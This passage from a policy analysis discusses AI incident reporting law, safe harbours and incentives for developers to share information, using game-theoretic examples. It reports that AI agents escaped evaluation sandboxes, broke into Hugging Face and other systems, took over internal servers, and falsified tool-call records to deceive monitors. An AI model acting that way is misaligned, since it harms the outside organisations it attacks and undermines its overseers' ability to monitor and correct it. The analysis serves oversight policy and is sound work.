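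Evidence from cybersecurity supports this argument less than one might expect. Companies apparently kept sharing when the Act's protections lapsed in 2025, so the protections were not strictly necessary. They were also not enough to sustain sharing, since CISA's automated feed had already shrunk while they were fully in force. But those companies were mostly reporting attacks by outsiders. A developer reporting a break-in by its own agent has much more to lose, so fear of liability may matter more.

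The main objection is that a safe harbour could excuse carelessness. Chris Inglis, when he was national cyber director, opposed immunity for companies that fail to protect critical infrastructure. Focus Technica's *National Cyber Director* quotes him as saying, "There should be liability." The law could also harm victims if it kept the report confidential and prevented them from recovering their costs.

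The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to improve American cyber defences, proposed giving the most important infrastructure companies some protection from lawsuits, as well as federal help and intelligence. In return, the companies would have to use appropriate security controls and share what they learned. According to Focus Technica, a later House bill kept the idea of identifying these companies but addressed neither the security standards nor liability. A safe harbour for AI companies could lose its obligations in the same way, which would make it hard to defend.

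### How much protection it takes

Complete immunity may be unnecessary, because a smaller fine could be enough to get companies to report. Suppose a developer would be fined $10 million for an incident, and there is a 30% chance that someone else will discover it. Silence then costs $3 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent if reporting brought the full fine, but would report if the fine for reported incidents were below $3 million.

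If the regulator halved the fine for companies that report, reporting would cost $5 million, which is still more than silence would cost. But if it also doubled the fine for companies that knowingly hide an incident, silence would cost $6 million on average. Reporting would then be cheaper, and the company would still be fined for its failure.

The result depends heavily on the chance of discovery. At 5%, the fine for hiding the incident would have to exceed $100 million before reporting became the cheaper choice. Outside evaluators who can search a company's records would raise that chance, so they would usefully supplement any safe harbour. Real companies also care about their reputations and can't calculate these odds precisely, but hiding an incident can still cost them less than reporting it.

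### Conditions for a better safe harbour

The law could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using a company's explanation of an incident as evidence, but still let them obtain the original logs and use those to hold the company liable. The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program already works roughly like this in civil cases. Engineers could then write "we ignored an alert" in a report without that sentence being used against the company in court. The company would also have to preserve its logs, since otherwise it could report an incident and then destroy the only usable evidence.

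A reporting deadline would prevent companies from waiting until a journalist asks about an incident. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour limit from 12 August, when it had documented the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have heard about it nearly four weeks earlier. A limit that starts only when a company notices an incident would reward companies that don't look for them, so it should start when the company notices or when a reasonable company would have noticed, whichever is earlier.

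Victims should hear from the company at least as soon as the government does, and they should keep the right to compensation. A developer that had to pay for a victim's investigation and repairs would still have a good reason to contain its agents, even if a regulator had reduced its fine. Preserving that right would also fit the task force's October demand for compensation.

It is hard to write a rule that excludes reckless conduct from legal protection. A company that is clearly warned that its agents are attacking strangers, and lets them continue, shouldn't be protected. The Hugging Face case was less clear because, by OpenAI's account, its responsible leaders didn't understand what the alerts meant. If any missed warning counts as recklessness, companies will leave missed warnings out of their reports, though these are what other developers most need to hear about. A workable rule might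 exclude a company only if someone with authority to stop the agent understood the danger and chose not to act.

The company should also have met basic security requirements before the incident, along the lines of the Solarium proposal. The October practices could supply some of these, such as restricted network access and protected logs. A small deployer couldn't reasonably meet all of them, so the requirements should depend on how capable the agent is and how much access it has.

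Agencies could adopt parts of this plan for their own fines without a new law, but only Congress could apply it to private lawsuits and state enforcement nationwide. The pending renewal of the 2015 Act would be a convenient opportunity, but lawmakers would have to protect explanations of agent failures as well as threat indicators, and decide whether a report to CAISI should get the same protection as one to CISA.

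## Mandatory reporting laws and their effect on voluntary sharing

California was the first US state to require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, but when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. The European Union already imposes reporting duties, and a US federal rule on cyber incidents is nearly finished.

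### Four laws compared

The California and New York laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act's duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations. The fourth law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), covers organisations in 16 sectors such as energy and healthcare, whether or not they use AI.

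| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from public-records requests | Anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2027 |
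| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Same definition | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having good reason to believe in it; 24 hours as in California | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notice as in California | Exempt, even after DIGIT passes a report to another agency | Anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2028 |
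| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, duties in force since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets | No routine publication |
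| CIRCIA, awaiting its final rule | Critical infrastructure organisations above small-business size, and some smaller ones | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | Exempt from public-records requests; courts can't admit the report as evidence | Anonymised findings every quarter |

California's entries follow the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and New York's follow the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The EU deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which companies, including OpenAI, sign voluntarily to show how they will comply with the EU AI Act. The Act itself only requires providers to report "without undue delay".

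New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a 24-hour notice to the police doesn't replace the 72-hour report to the state. Illinois' law also requires independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard for the most advanced developers.

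CIRCIA has taken much longer. Congress passed it in 2022, and CISA published a draft rule in April 2024. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and two later targets. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, but industry and members of Congress objected to its breadth, so the final number may be lower.

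None of the four laws would require a report from the accounting firm whose agent registered an imaginary bakery, because the firm only uses an agent and nobody broke into a system. The laws also don't require a developer to warn an organisation harmed by the developer's agent. Even if the Medicare breach had met one of the laws' definitions, OpenAI could have complied by telling a regulator without warning Services Australia.

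### Why the attack fell below California's threshold

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
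3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage from the Hugging Face attack, which rules out the first three. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

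The fourth definition comes closer to applying. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Some agents falsified records of their tool calls, which a lawyer could describe as deceiving OpenAI's monitors. The state could answer that these were small experiments and did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. METR and Redwood published the evidence of falsification 16 days after the hearing, so the public discussion of the threshold took place without it.

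The developer first decides whether a case is serious enough to report, so the state may never hear about cases the developer considers too minor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

An earlier New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, had broader wording. It counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording describes an agent's uninstructed actions much better. But the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024.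 Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for a stronger SB 53.

California can still investigate an incident that nobody had to report. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an inquiry into the attack.

### The same attack under the other laws

The attack probably wouldn't have qualified under New York's law either, since that law uses California's definition. If it had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it to New York and until 4 August to report it to California, counting from the day its staff found Hugging Face's credentials.

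CIRCIA would have put the duty to report on the victim. If Hugging Face is large enough to qualify, it would have had 72 hours to report from when it reasonably believed a substantial incident had occurred. OpenAI might have had to report too, because its agents also took over OpenAI's own servers. The draft rule covers incidents that endanger a system "without lawful authority", but it isn't obvious how that phrase applies to a company's own agents.

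In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code gave OpenAI five days to report it, until 25 July. The Code also calls for updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports should analyse the cause and can include patterns of near-misses, so the AI Office could eventually receive a fuller account than either state law requires.

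But the notice did not oblige anyone outside OpenAI to investigate. GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, points out that the EU regime does not require an independent investigation or a routine way for developers to share lessons across the industry. The AI Office may ask for documents or evaluate a model itself, but the Act does not require it to do either.

### California's first anonymised summary

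SB 53 keeps individual reports out of public records but lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The public gets a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of official reports.

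The summary will be a difficult test of whether a government can publish lessons from incidents without naming the developers. If the reporting threshold is so high that no developer has reported anything, the summary will contain little. If there have been only one or two incidents, combining them will barely hide their sources. According to CalMatters (2025), the summary may show how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not which models pose the threat.

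The reports may also contain too little to learn from. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The list doesn't include the agent's transcript, the control that failed or the fix. Unless developers volunteer these details, the Office of Emergency Services can't pass on what they would teach.

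A useful summary would at least include which kind of control failed and how the developer found out. Other developers could learn what to check from a summary such as "A monitor didn't cover test runs, and an outside company discovered the intrusion first," but not from an annual count of incidents.

New York has a year longer to prepare its report and more freedom over the contents, which can include any information that DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) also lets DIGIT write rules requiring more information after an incident, and rules on "sharing plans and protocols". DIGIT could use these rules to require information about causes and repairs. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through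 an existing platform for financial regulators, which would give analysts more cases to combine.

### GovAI's recommendations

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of GovAI made seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

1. Require reports of near-misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
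4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that reward early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure the industry hears the lessons.

The second would have made the most difference in July if lawmakers had also lowered the harm threshold. SB 53 already covers some internal incidents, but nearly all of them must cause injury or enormous damage before the law applies. The fourth would help victims such as the Canadian government website whose attackers resembled OpenAI's agents but could not be confidently traced.

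The Frontier Model Forum disagrees most clearly with the first recommendation. It would leave most near-misses to voluntary channels, and it warns that broad definitions could bury serious cases under many minor ones. A model that tries a blocked web address has technically come close to breaking a limit, and a developer may see thousands of such attempts. But AI has few reliable voluntary channels for near-misses, so regulators would rarely hear of them if all reporting were voluntary.

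A compromise would be to require individual reports only when an agent defeats at least one safeguard meant to separate it from the outside world. Developers could report other blocked attempts as quarterly totals. This rule would have required OpenAI to report that its agents took over an internal package server on 5 July, six days before they entered Hugging Face. With a 72-hour deadline, a regulator could have known by 8 July. The regulator might not have understood the danger better than OpenAI did, but it could have asked why the evaluations had resumed.

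### The Forum's three warnings

New York's 72-hour deadline illustrates the Forum's warning about accidental reporting duties. The clock can start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If one developer tells another about a trick that agents use to deceive monitors, the second may search its own logs, find the same trick and then have three days to report it, so its lawyers might prefer that it not search.

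Legislators could reduce this problem by stating that a warning from another company doesn't start the reporting period. They could also give developers a short, fixed time to investigate before that period begins. Anything a developer confirms about its own models should still be reportable, since otherwise companies could keep incidents from regulators by discussing them in a private forum first.

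The warning about rushed analysis applies less to these laws. California and New York ask for a short first statement and accept amendments, the EU Code has staged reports, and CIRCIA allows supplements. The hardest part of a first report is explaining why the incident qualifies. Under the state laws' fourth definition, a developer would have to judge within days whether its model's deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A box on the form marked "may qualify, still investigating" would let the developer report before deciding.

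The Forum's warning about the capacity to respond is convincing. California's Office of Emergency Services has to review developers' reports, but SB 53 doesn't require it to investigate or order a repair. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences these reports will have. It also notes that the law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, although they may be the first to see an agent misbehave. New York will have more support because a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

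CISA faces the largest mismatch between the reports it could receive and the staff it has to handle them. CIRCIA is supposed to let it help victims quickly, find trends across sectors and warn others, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). If even 5% of the 316,000 organisations filed one report a year, CISA would receive about 15,800, or 43 a day. Its depleted staff could easily end up storing reports instead of acting on them.

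GovAI's recommendations on preserving data and checking repairs would help here. If a developer has to keep its logs, investigators can return to a case when they have time. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that CISA's draft would require organisations to keep records for two years.

### Do reporting duties discourage voluntary reports?

Companies might share less voluntarily once the law sets a minimum for what they must report. Their lawyers could treat the required report as all the company needs to share, or worry that an informal conversation will contradict it. Engineers who spend their time on required reports also have less time to warn others.

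*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a U.S. federal count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. Of 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accepted another agency's form. These figures show that reporting is wasteful, but they don't show that it reduces voluntary sharing, and there is little direct evidence that it does.

There is better evidence that voluntary reporting leaves large gaps. The government relied on it until attacks such as SolarWinds, in which Russian intelligence reached federal agencies through a software update, and the shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline. Those attacks persuaded Congress to pass CIRCIA, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*. The decline of CISA's automated feed is further evidence of these gaps. Voluntary sharing among AI developers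 is hard to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how the Forum's agreement works in practice are unclear.

Experience in aviation suggests that requiring reports of the worst events need not stop people from voluntarily reporting others. Airlines and pilots must report accidents to federal investigators, yet pilots still send NASA large numbers of voluntary reports. AI companies might behave differently, because pilots can have a penalty waived for reporting voluntarily and AI companies have no such incentive.

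CIRCIA may encourage voluntary reports. The statute extends its protections, including the ban on using a report as evidence, to organisations that report cyber incidents voluntarily. A developer that was unsure whether its agent's break-in counted as a reportable incident could report it to CISA with less legal risk.

CISA could measure the effect by publishing how many voluntary reports it receives in the year before the rule takes effect and the year after. It should count reports from organisations outside the rule separately, because companies that are now required to report can file fewer voluntary reports without having become less candid.

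*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. The combination works only if each kind of report has a distinct purpose. Healey's argument is most helpful here because he wants governments to decide how they will use a report, then set its deadline and contents to suit that use.

Under his approach, an agent's break-in at another company would call for at least three reports with different deadlines. The victim needs a warning within hours. A regulator deciding whether similar agents should keep running needs a report within a day or two. The explanation that other developers need may take weeks. A single 15-day report would reach the victim too late and would be due before the analysis was complete.

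The first two reports are good candidates for a legal requirement, because delay can hurt people who have no other way to find out about the problem. The third depends more on the engineers' willingness to explain what went wrong. Regulators could require a final report, but a company that wants to reveal little can meet every requirement without writing anything others can learn from. Voluntary exchanges would still be better for sharing unfinished theories and minor near-misses.

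### Federal proposals

No federal law yet specifically requires AI developers to report an agent's uninstructed actions. Jay Clayton's task force is considering whether to recommend a mandatory reporting system in February. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a separate proposal that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal is a policy framework, not a bill. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a federal AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training he blames for the Hugging Face attack.

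A federal standard could take effect through the states even without an act of Congress. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead of the state's, but a developer that does so and breaks the federal standard violates state law. If the task force wrote a voluntary standard with a suitable deadline, the states could make it enforceable against every developer that chose this route. New York would also require copies of the federal reports. The October Key Practices would probably not qualify, because they recommend that companies report but don't set a comparable deadline.

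None of these measures creates a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. Such a body would provide the independent inquiries that GovAI has called for. The closest recent precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents. In 2024 it published a detailed, critical report on security failures at Microsoft, although it had no power to demand documents. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks.

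A new board for AI incidents would need the power to obtain transcripts, since a developer could otherwise choose which evidence to share, as OpenAI did at first with METR and Redwood. It would also need members an administration could not dismiss during an inquiry, and a duty to publish information other developers can use. Congress would have to pass a law to give the board access to transcripts and protect its members from dismissal.

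## Competition and the incentive to share

A law can require a developer to report a serious break-in, but most of the information that other developers could learn from falls below any legal threshold for reporting. A developer that explains how its agent escaped a sandbox bears all the disadvantages of disclosure, while its competitors get much of the benefit. Whether it shares anyway depends on what it expects in return and on whether anyone would notice if it didn't.

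### What a developer can lose

A detailed incident report can reveal a company's training and test methods. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed a passage about how it trained and used its internal research model. Anthropic warned investors that hackers or insiders might steal proprietary information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that protects such information from theft will be reluctant to share it with competitors.

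Reports can also show competitors what unreleased models can do. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but competitors still learned something about the models. Anthropic may not have minded, because the discovery was also good publicity for them. A report that a model had escaped from a sandbox would also reveal its skill, but would be much worse publicity.

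Customers' trust matters most to companies that use safety as a selling point. Anthropic emphasises safety to attract business customers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company told investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

A company preparing a share offering has more to lose from disclosing incidents. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on 1 June, so the offering was already under way when it disclosed three break-ins on 30 July. It disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in October, the month it made the filing public. CBS News reported that the company was expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $10 billion.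 Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that in September lawyers were also working on a listing for OpenAI.

But a public offering also gives a company a reason to disclose risks, because investors can sue if it hides them. Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, and acknowledged that its models might gain access to other organisations' systems. There is no public evidence that either company delayed an incident report to protect its listing.

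### What it can gain

The most direct benefit of sharing is that one company can warn another. If Anthropic had immediately noticed its first breach, in April, and told Google, Google could have checked its own test machines before Gemini's breaches in May. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*). The work had reportedly been going on for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

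A developer may also gain credibility by sharing, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and the White House task force publicly rebuked it. OpenAI's slow warning to Australia also went badly. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, conceded in October that the company should have been "a lot faster", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. He promised to alert affected organisations as soon as OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred, but set no deadline. He also backed common reporting rules, which would bind OpenAI's competitors too.

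All developers gain if fewer agents fail, because the public may not distinguish one developer from another. Anthropic warns in its filing that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* compares such an incident with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, and the industry set up an institute to improve safety at every operator's plants only after the accident, in December 1979. A shared benefit gives each company only a weak incentive to report, since each would prefer the others to do it.

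### When sharing replaces a company's own spending

Economists call this free-riding. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled it with two firms, each protecting one set of information. Each firm chooses its security spending *x* to minimise

*P*(*x*, *θy*) × *L* + *x*,

where *L* is the loss from a breach, *y* is the other firm's spending, and *θ* is the fraction of its security knowledge that the other firm shares. The probability of a breach, *P*, falls as either *x* or *θy* rises, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

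In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million on security if they did not share, and an enforceable agreement makes each share half of what it learns. Each then spends about $6.7 million and receives knowledge worth about $3.3 million from the other. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

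Security can also rise or fall, depending on how well shared knowledge substitutes for a firm's own work. Under one formula in the paper, a firm facing a loss of 100 spends 9 on security when it works alone and has a 10% chance of a breach. If it receives shared knowledge worth 3, it cuts its spending to 4 and the chance falls to 5%. Under another formula, sharing raises the chance slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the firm cuts its spending by more than the shared knowledge makes up for. The firm still benefits, because it saves more on security than it adds in expected losses. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone else, so a developer could save money while an organisation like Services Australia bore the extra risk.

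Firms free-ride in two ways. First, each firm spends too little because it ignores the benefit to the other. In the $10 million example, under a breach formula from the paper, the firms' combined costs would be lowest if each spent about $7.8 million instead of $6.7 million. Second, if the firms can choose how much to share, neither shares anything. When one firm shares more, the other cuts its own spending and has less knowledge to share in return.

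Gordon and colleagues reached this result even though they assumed that neither firm gains customers when the other suffers a breach. Firms that do compete for customers are probably more tempted to stay silent. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

### When sharing encourages more spending

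*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms that sell similar products, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about sharing than work that leaves competition out. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares may lose customers if news of its breaches leaks out. But customers may trust both products more when they know the firms cooperate.

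If that gain in trust is positive, sharing by one firm leads the other to share and invest more. Larger firms share more because they earn the benefit on more sales. Fiercer competition also encourages sharing, because sharing increases demand for the competitor's product. The competitor then has less need to cut its prices, and both firms earn more.

The result reverses if cooperation makes customers more nervous, and neither firm shares. Sharing also becomes less attractive when it lowers a competitor's cost per sale, because the competitor can then undercut the firm that helped it. An AI developer gives away little commercial advantage by explaining a badly configured sandbox, but sharing a cheaper way to monitor every customer's agent could help a competitor lower its prices.

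Leaks can end cooperation. In January 2003 the security company NGSS cut ties with the CERT reporting centre, accusing it of passing NGSS's vulnerability information to third parties, including potential competitors.

Both papers called for rigorous empirical studies, but good tests are still scarce because outsiders rarely see what companies exchange. Events in the summer of 2026 give some support to Gal-Or and Ghose. Within three weeks of OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack, cases at Anthropic and Meta also became public. OpenAI's openness may have encouraged the other two companies, but they may also have searched their records because of the news, or come forward because they expected someone to expose them. The decline of CISA's automated feed, on the other hand, may reflect the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues predicted.

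### An illustrative exchange between two developers

A simple game with invented numbers shows what could keep two competing developers sharing. In each round, each developer has one useful finding. Sharing it harms the sharer by *c* = 3, through lost advantage and embarrassment, and benefits the other developer by *b* = 4.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A loses 3, B gets 4 |
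| **A withholds** | A gets 4, B loses 3 | Both get 0 |

In a single round, A does better by 3 if it withholds, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both developers withhold and get nothing, although each would have gotten 1 if both had shared.

Repetition changes this if withholding is visible and permanently ends cooperation. Let *δ* be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. Sharing forever is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*), while withholding yields *b* once and nothing afterwards. A developer therefore does at least as well by sharing if *δ* is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.75 when *c* is 3 and 0.25 when *c* is 1.

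Real companies can often hide an incident. Suppose the other developer notices withholding only with probability *q*. A developer that withholds saves *c* now and risks losing all future cooperation, so sharing holds if

(*b* − *c*)*δq* ≥ *c*(1 − *δ*).

The table gives the lowest *q* that keeps both developers sharing.

| Cost of sharing | Patient developers (*δ* = 0.9) | Less patient developers (*δ* = 0.7) |
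|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | Impossible |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

At *δ* = 0.9, a developer that risks a lot by sharing will share only if others would discover about one in three hidden incidents. If it risks little, one in 27 is enough. A government can therefore encourage sharing by making reports less damaging to file if it can't inspect every company, or by inspecting more if it can't reduce the damage.

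The substitution stops working when *δ* is below *c*/*b*. Even perfect detection then fails, and only a lower cost will help. This could happen if developers expect the race to be decided soon. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic claims in its filing that it will lose to competitors unless it uses AI to build better AI. A company that thinks this way may care little about warnings it might receive in three years.

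When a developer shares nothing, its partners also cannot easily tell whether it is hiding an incident, had none, or failed to notice one, as happened to Anthropic in Philadelphia. If they stopped working with it over an honest oversight, they would lose its later warnings as well. Suspending cooperation temporarily would be safer, but a milder penalty requires better detection to deter concealment.

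### Comparing the possible incentives

Members-only access, legal protection, audits, procurement conditions and insurance work on different parts of the game.

| Measure | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Members-only access | Makes exclusion costly and limits leaks | Leaves non-members' customers without warnings |
| Legal protection | Lowers *c* | Doesn't protect trade secrets from competitors |
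| Audits | Raise *q* | Auditors need access and independence |
| Procurement conditions | Add a penalty for hiding incidents | Work only on companies that want the contracts |
| Insurance | Lowers *c* through discounts, or adds a penalty | Insurers may charge more after each report |

Members-only access encourages sharing only if members who contribute nothing can lose it. Otherwise a developer can pay the membership fee and collect warnings without sharing any of its own. A forum could reserve detailed analyses and tests for members that contribute but send urgent warnings to everyone, so that customers aren't put at risk because their supplier doesn't share.

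Legal protection removes the part of the cost that comes from lawsuits and fines, but not the part that comes from a competitor copying a test method or a customer leaving. If it lowers *c* from 3 to 2, the required detection rate at *δ* = 0.9 falls from 33% to 11%.

Audits are the most direct way to raise *q*, and Gordon and colleagues also thought that incentives would need more formal auditing. The present chance of detection is probably low. GovAI found that current rules do not reliably get incidents reported. The Slovenian article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in Delo, gives CAISSI's annual budget as $15 million. That is more than the Associated Press reported, but still little for checking several of the world's richest technology companies. The auditors the White House Accord requires could help if they compared a company's internal incident records with what it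 had told others.

A government could require its suppliers to report control incidents and near-misses, and cancel the contracts of those that hide them. Suppose a cancelled contract costs a developer 6 in the example. With *c* = 3 and *δ* = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9, so a developer caught hiding an incident loses 15 in total. Sharing then holds if *q* is at least 0.2, compared with 0.33 without the contract penalty. The contract should penalize only concealment, because penalizing the incidents themselves would give suppliers another reason to hide them.

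Insurance can work in a similar way. Insurers could discount premiums for companies that share near-misses, and refuse to pay for incidents that a company concealed. Gordon and colleagues suggested government-subsidised insurance, but warned that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches. A company with cheap cover might take less care. Insurers also need data to set sensible prices, and Hoefer expects incident records to help them see which controls reduce risk. Because there are so few frontier developers, insurers may find it easier to start with the thousands of businesses that deploy agents.

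Gordon and colleagues worked out a more radical scheme, in which each member of a sharing organisation pays for the other members' actual losses and receives a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then care about the others' breaches as much as its own. But the organisation would have to verify every loss and know how likely each firm was to suffer one. Competing AI developers such as OpenAI and Google also seem unlikely to agree to pay for each other's accidents.

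Audits and legal protection look like the best combination to try first, because they work on different sides of the inequality and neither depends on a company wanting a government contract.

### Where the example breaks down

Unequal firms may have no reason to trade information. Suppose a leading developer's findings are worth 4 to a small competitor, but the competitor's are worth only 1 to the leader. If the leader loses 3 by sharing, it ends up 2 worse off in every round, and neither patience nor detection can make sharing worthwhile. Gal-Or and Ghose found that larger firms benefit more from sharing, but their preliminary work on unequal firms suggested that the firm better at using shared information might share less. A small firm could offer something else, such as reports from an industry the leader rarely sees.

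Reciprocal sharing works poorly with open-weight developers. They can learn from other companies' warnings but have few to offer in return, because they often have no records of what users' agents do. Excluding them would be a poor punishment, since their users could keep running models they had already downloaded but would no longer be warned of the risks. A forum might ask these developers for test results instead of incident reports.

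The government buys and regulates AI, so it is not a neutral recipient of reports, and it can change the consequences of a report after receiving it. Anthropic listed selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government procurement among its risks, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that cites Politico. The Pentagon had earlier called the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow some offensive uses of its tools. That dispute did not involve incident reports, but a supplier that has been through it may hesitate to report its failures to the same government. Having different officials receive reports and award contracts would help.

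The game also leaves out the victims. Two developers could share all their information with each other and still never tell an organisation that their agents broke into, because that organisation has nothing to offer them in the next round.

### Closed forums and the advantage of incumbents

Members-only access rewards sharing, but it can also keep competitors out, even if the members don't intend it to. A small developer that can't join a forum learns about common weaknesses later, so its agents fail more often and its customers have a reason to switch to a member's product.

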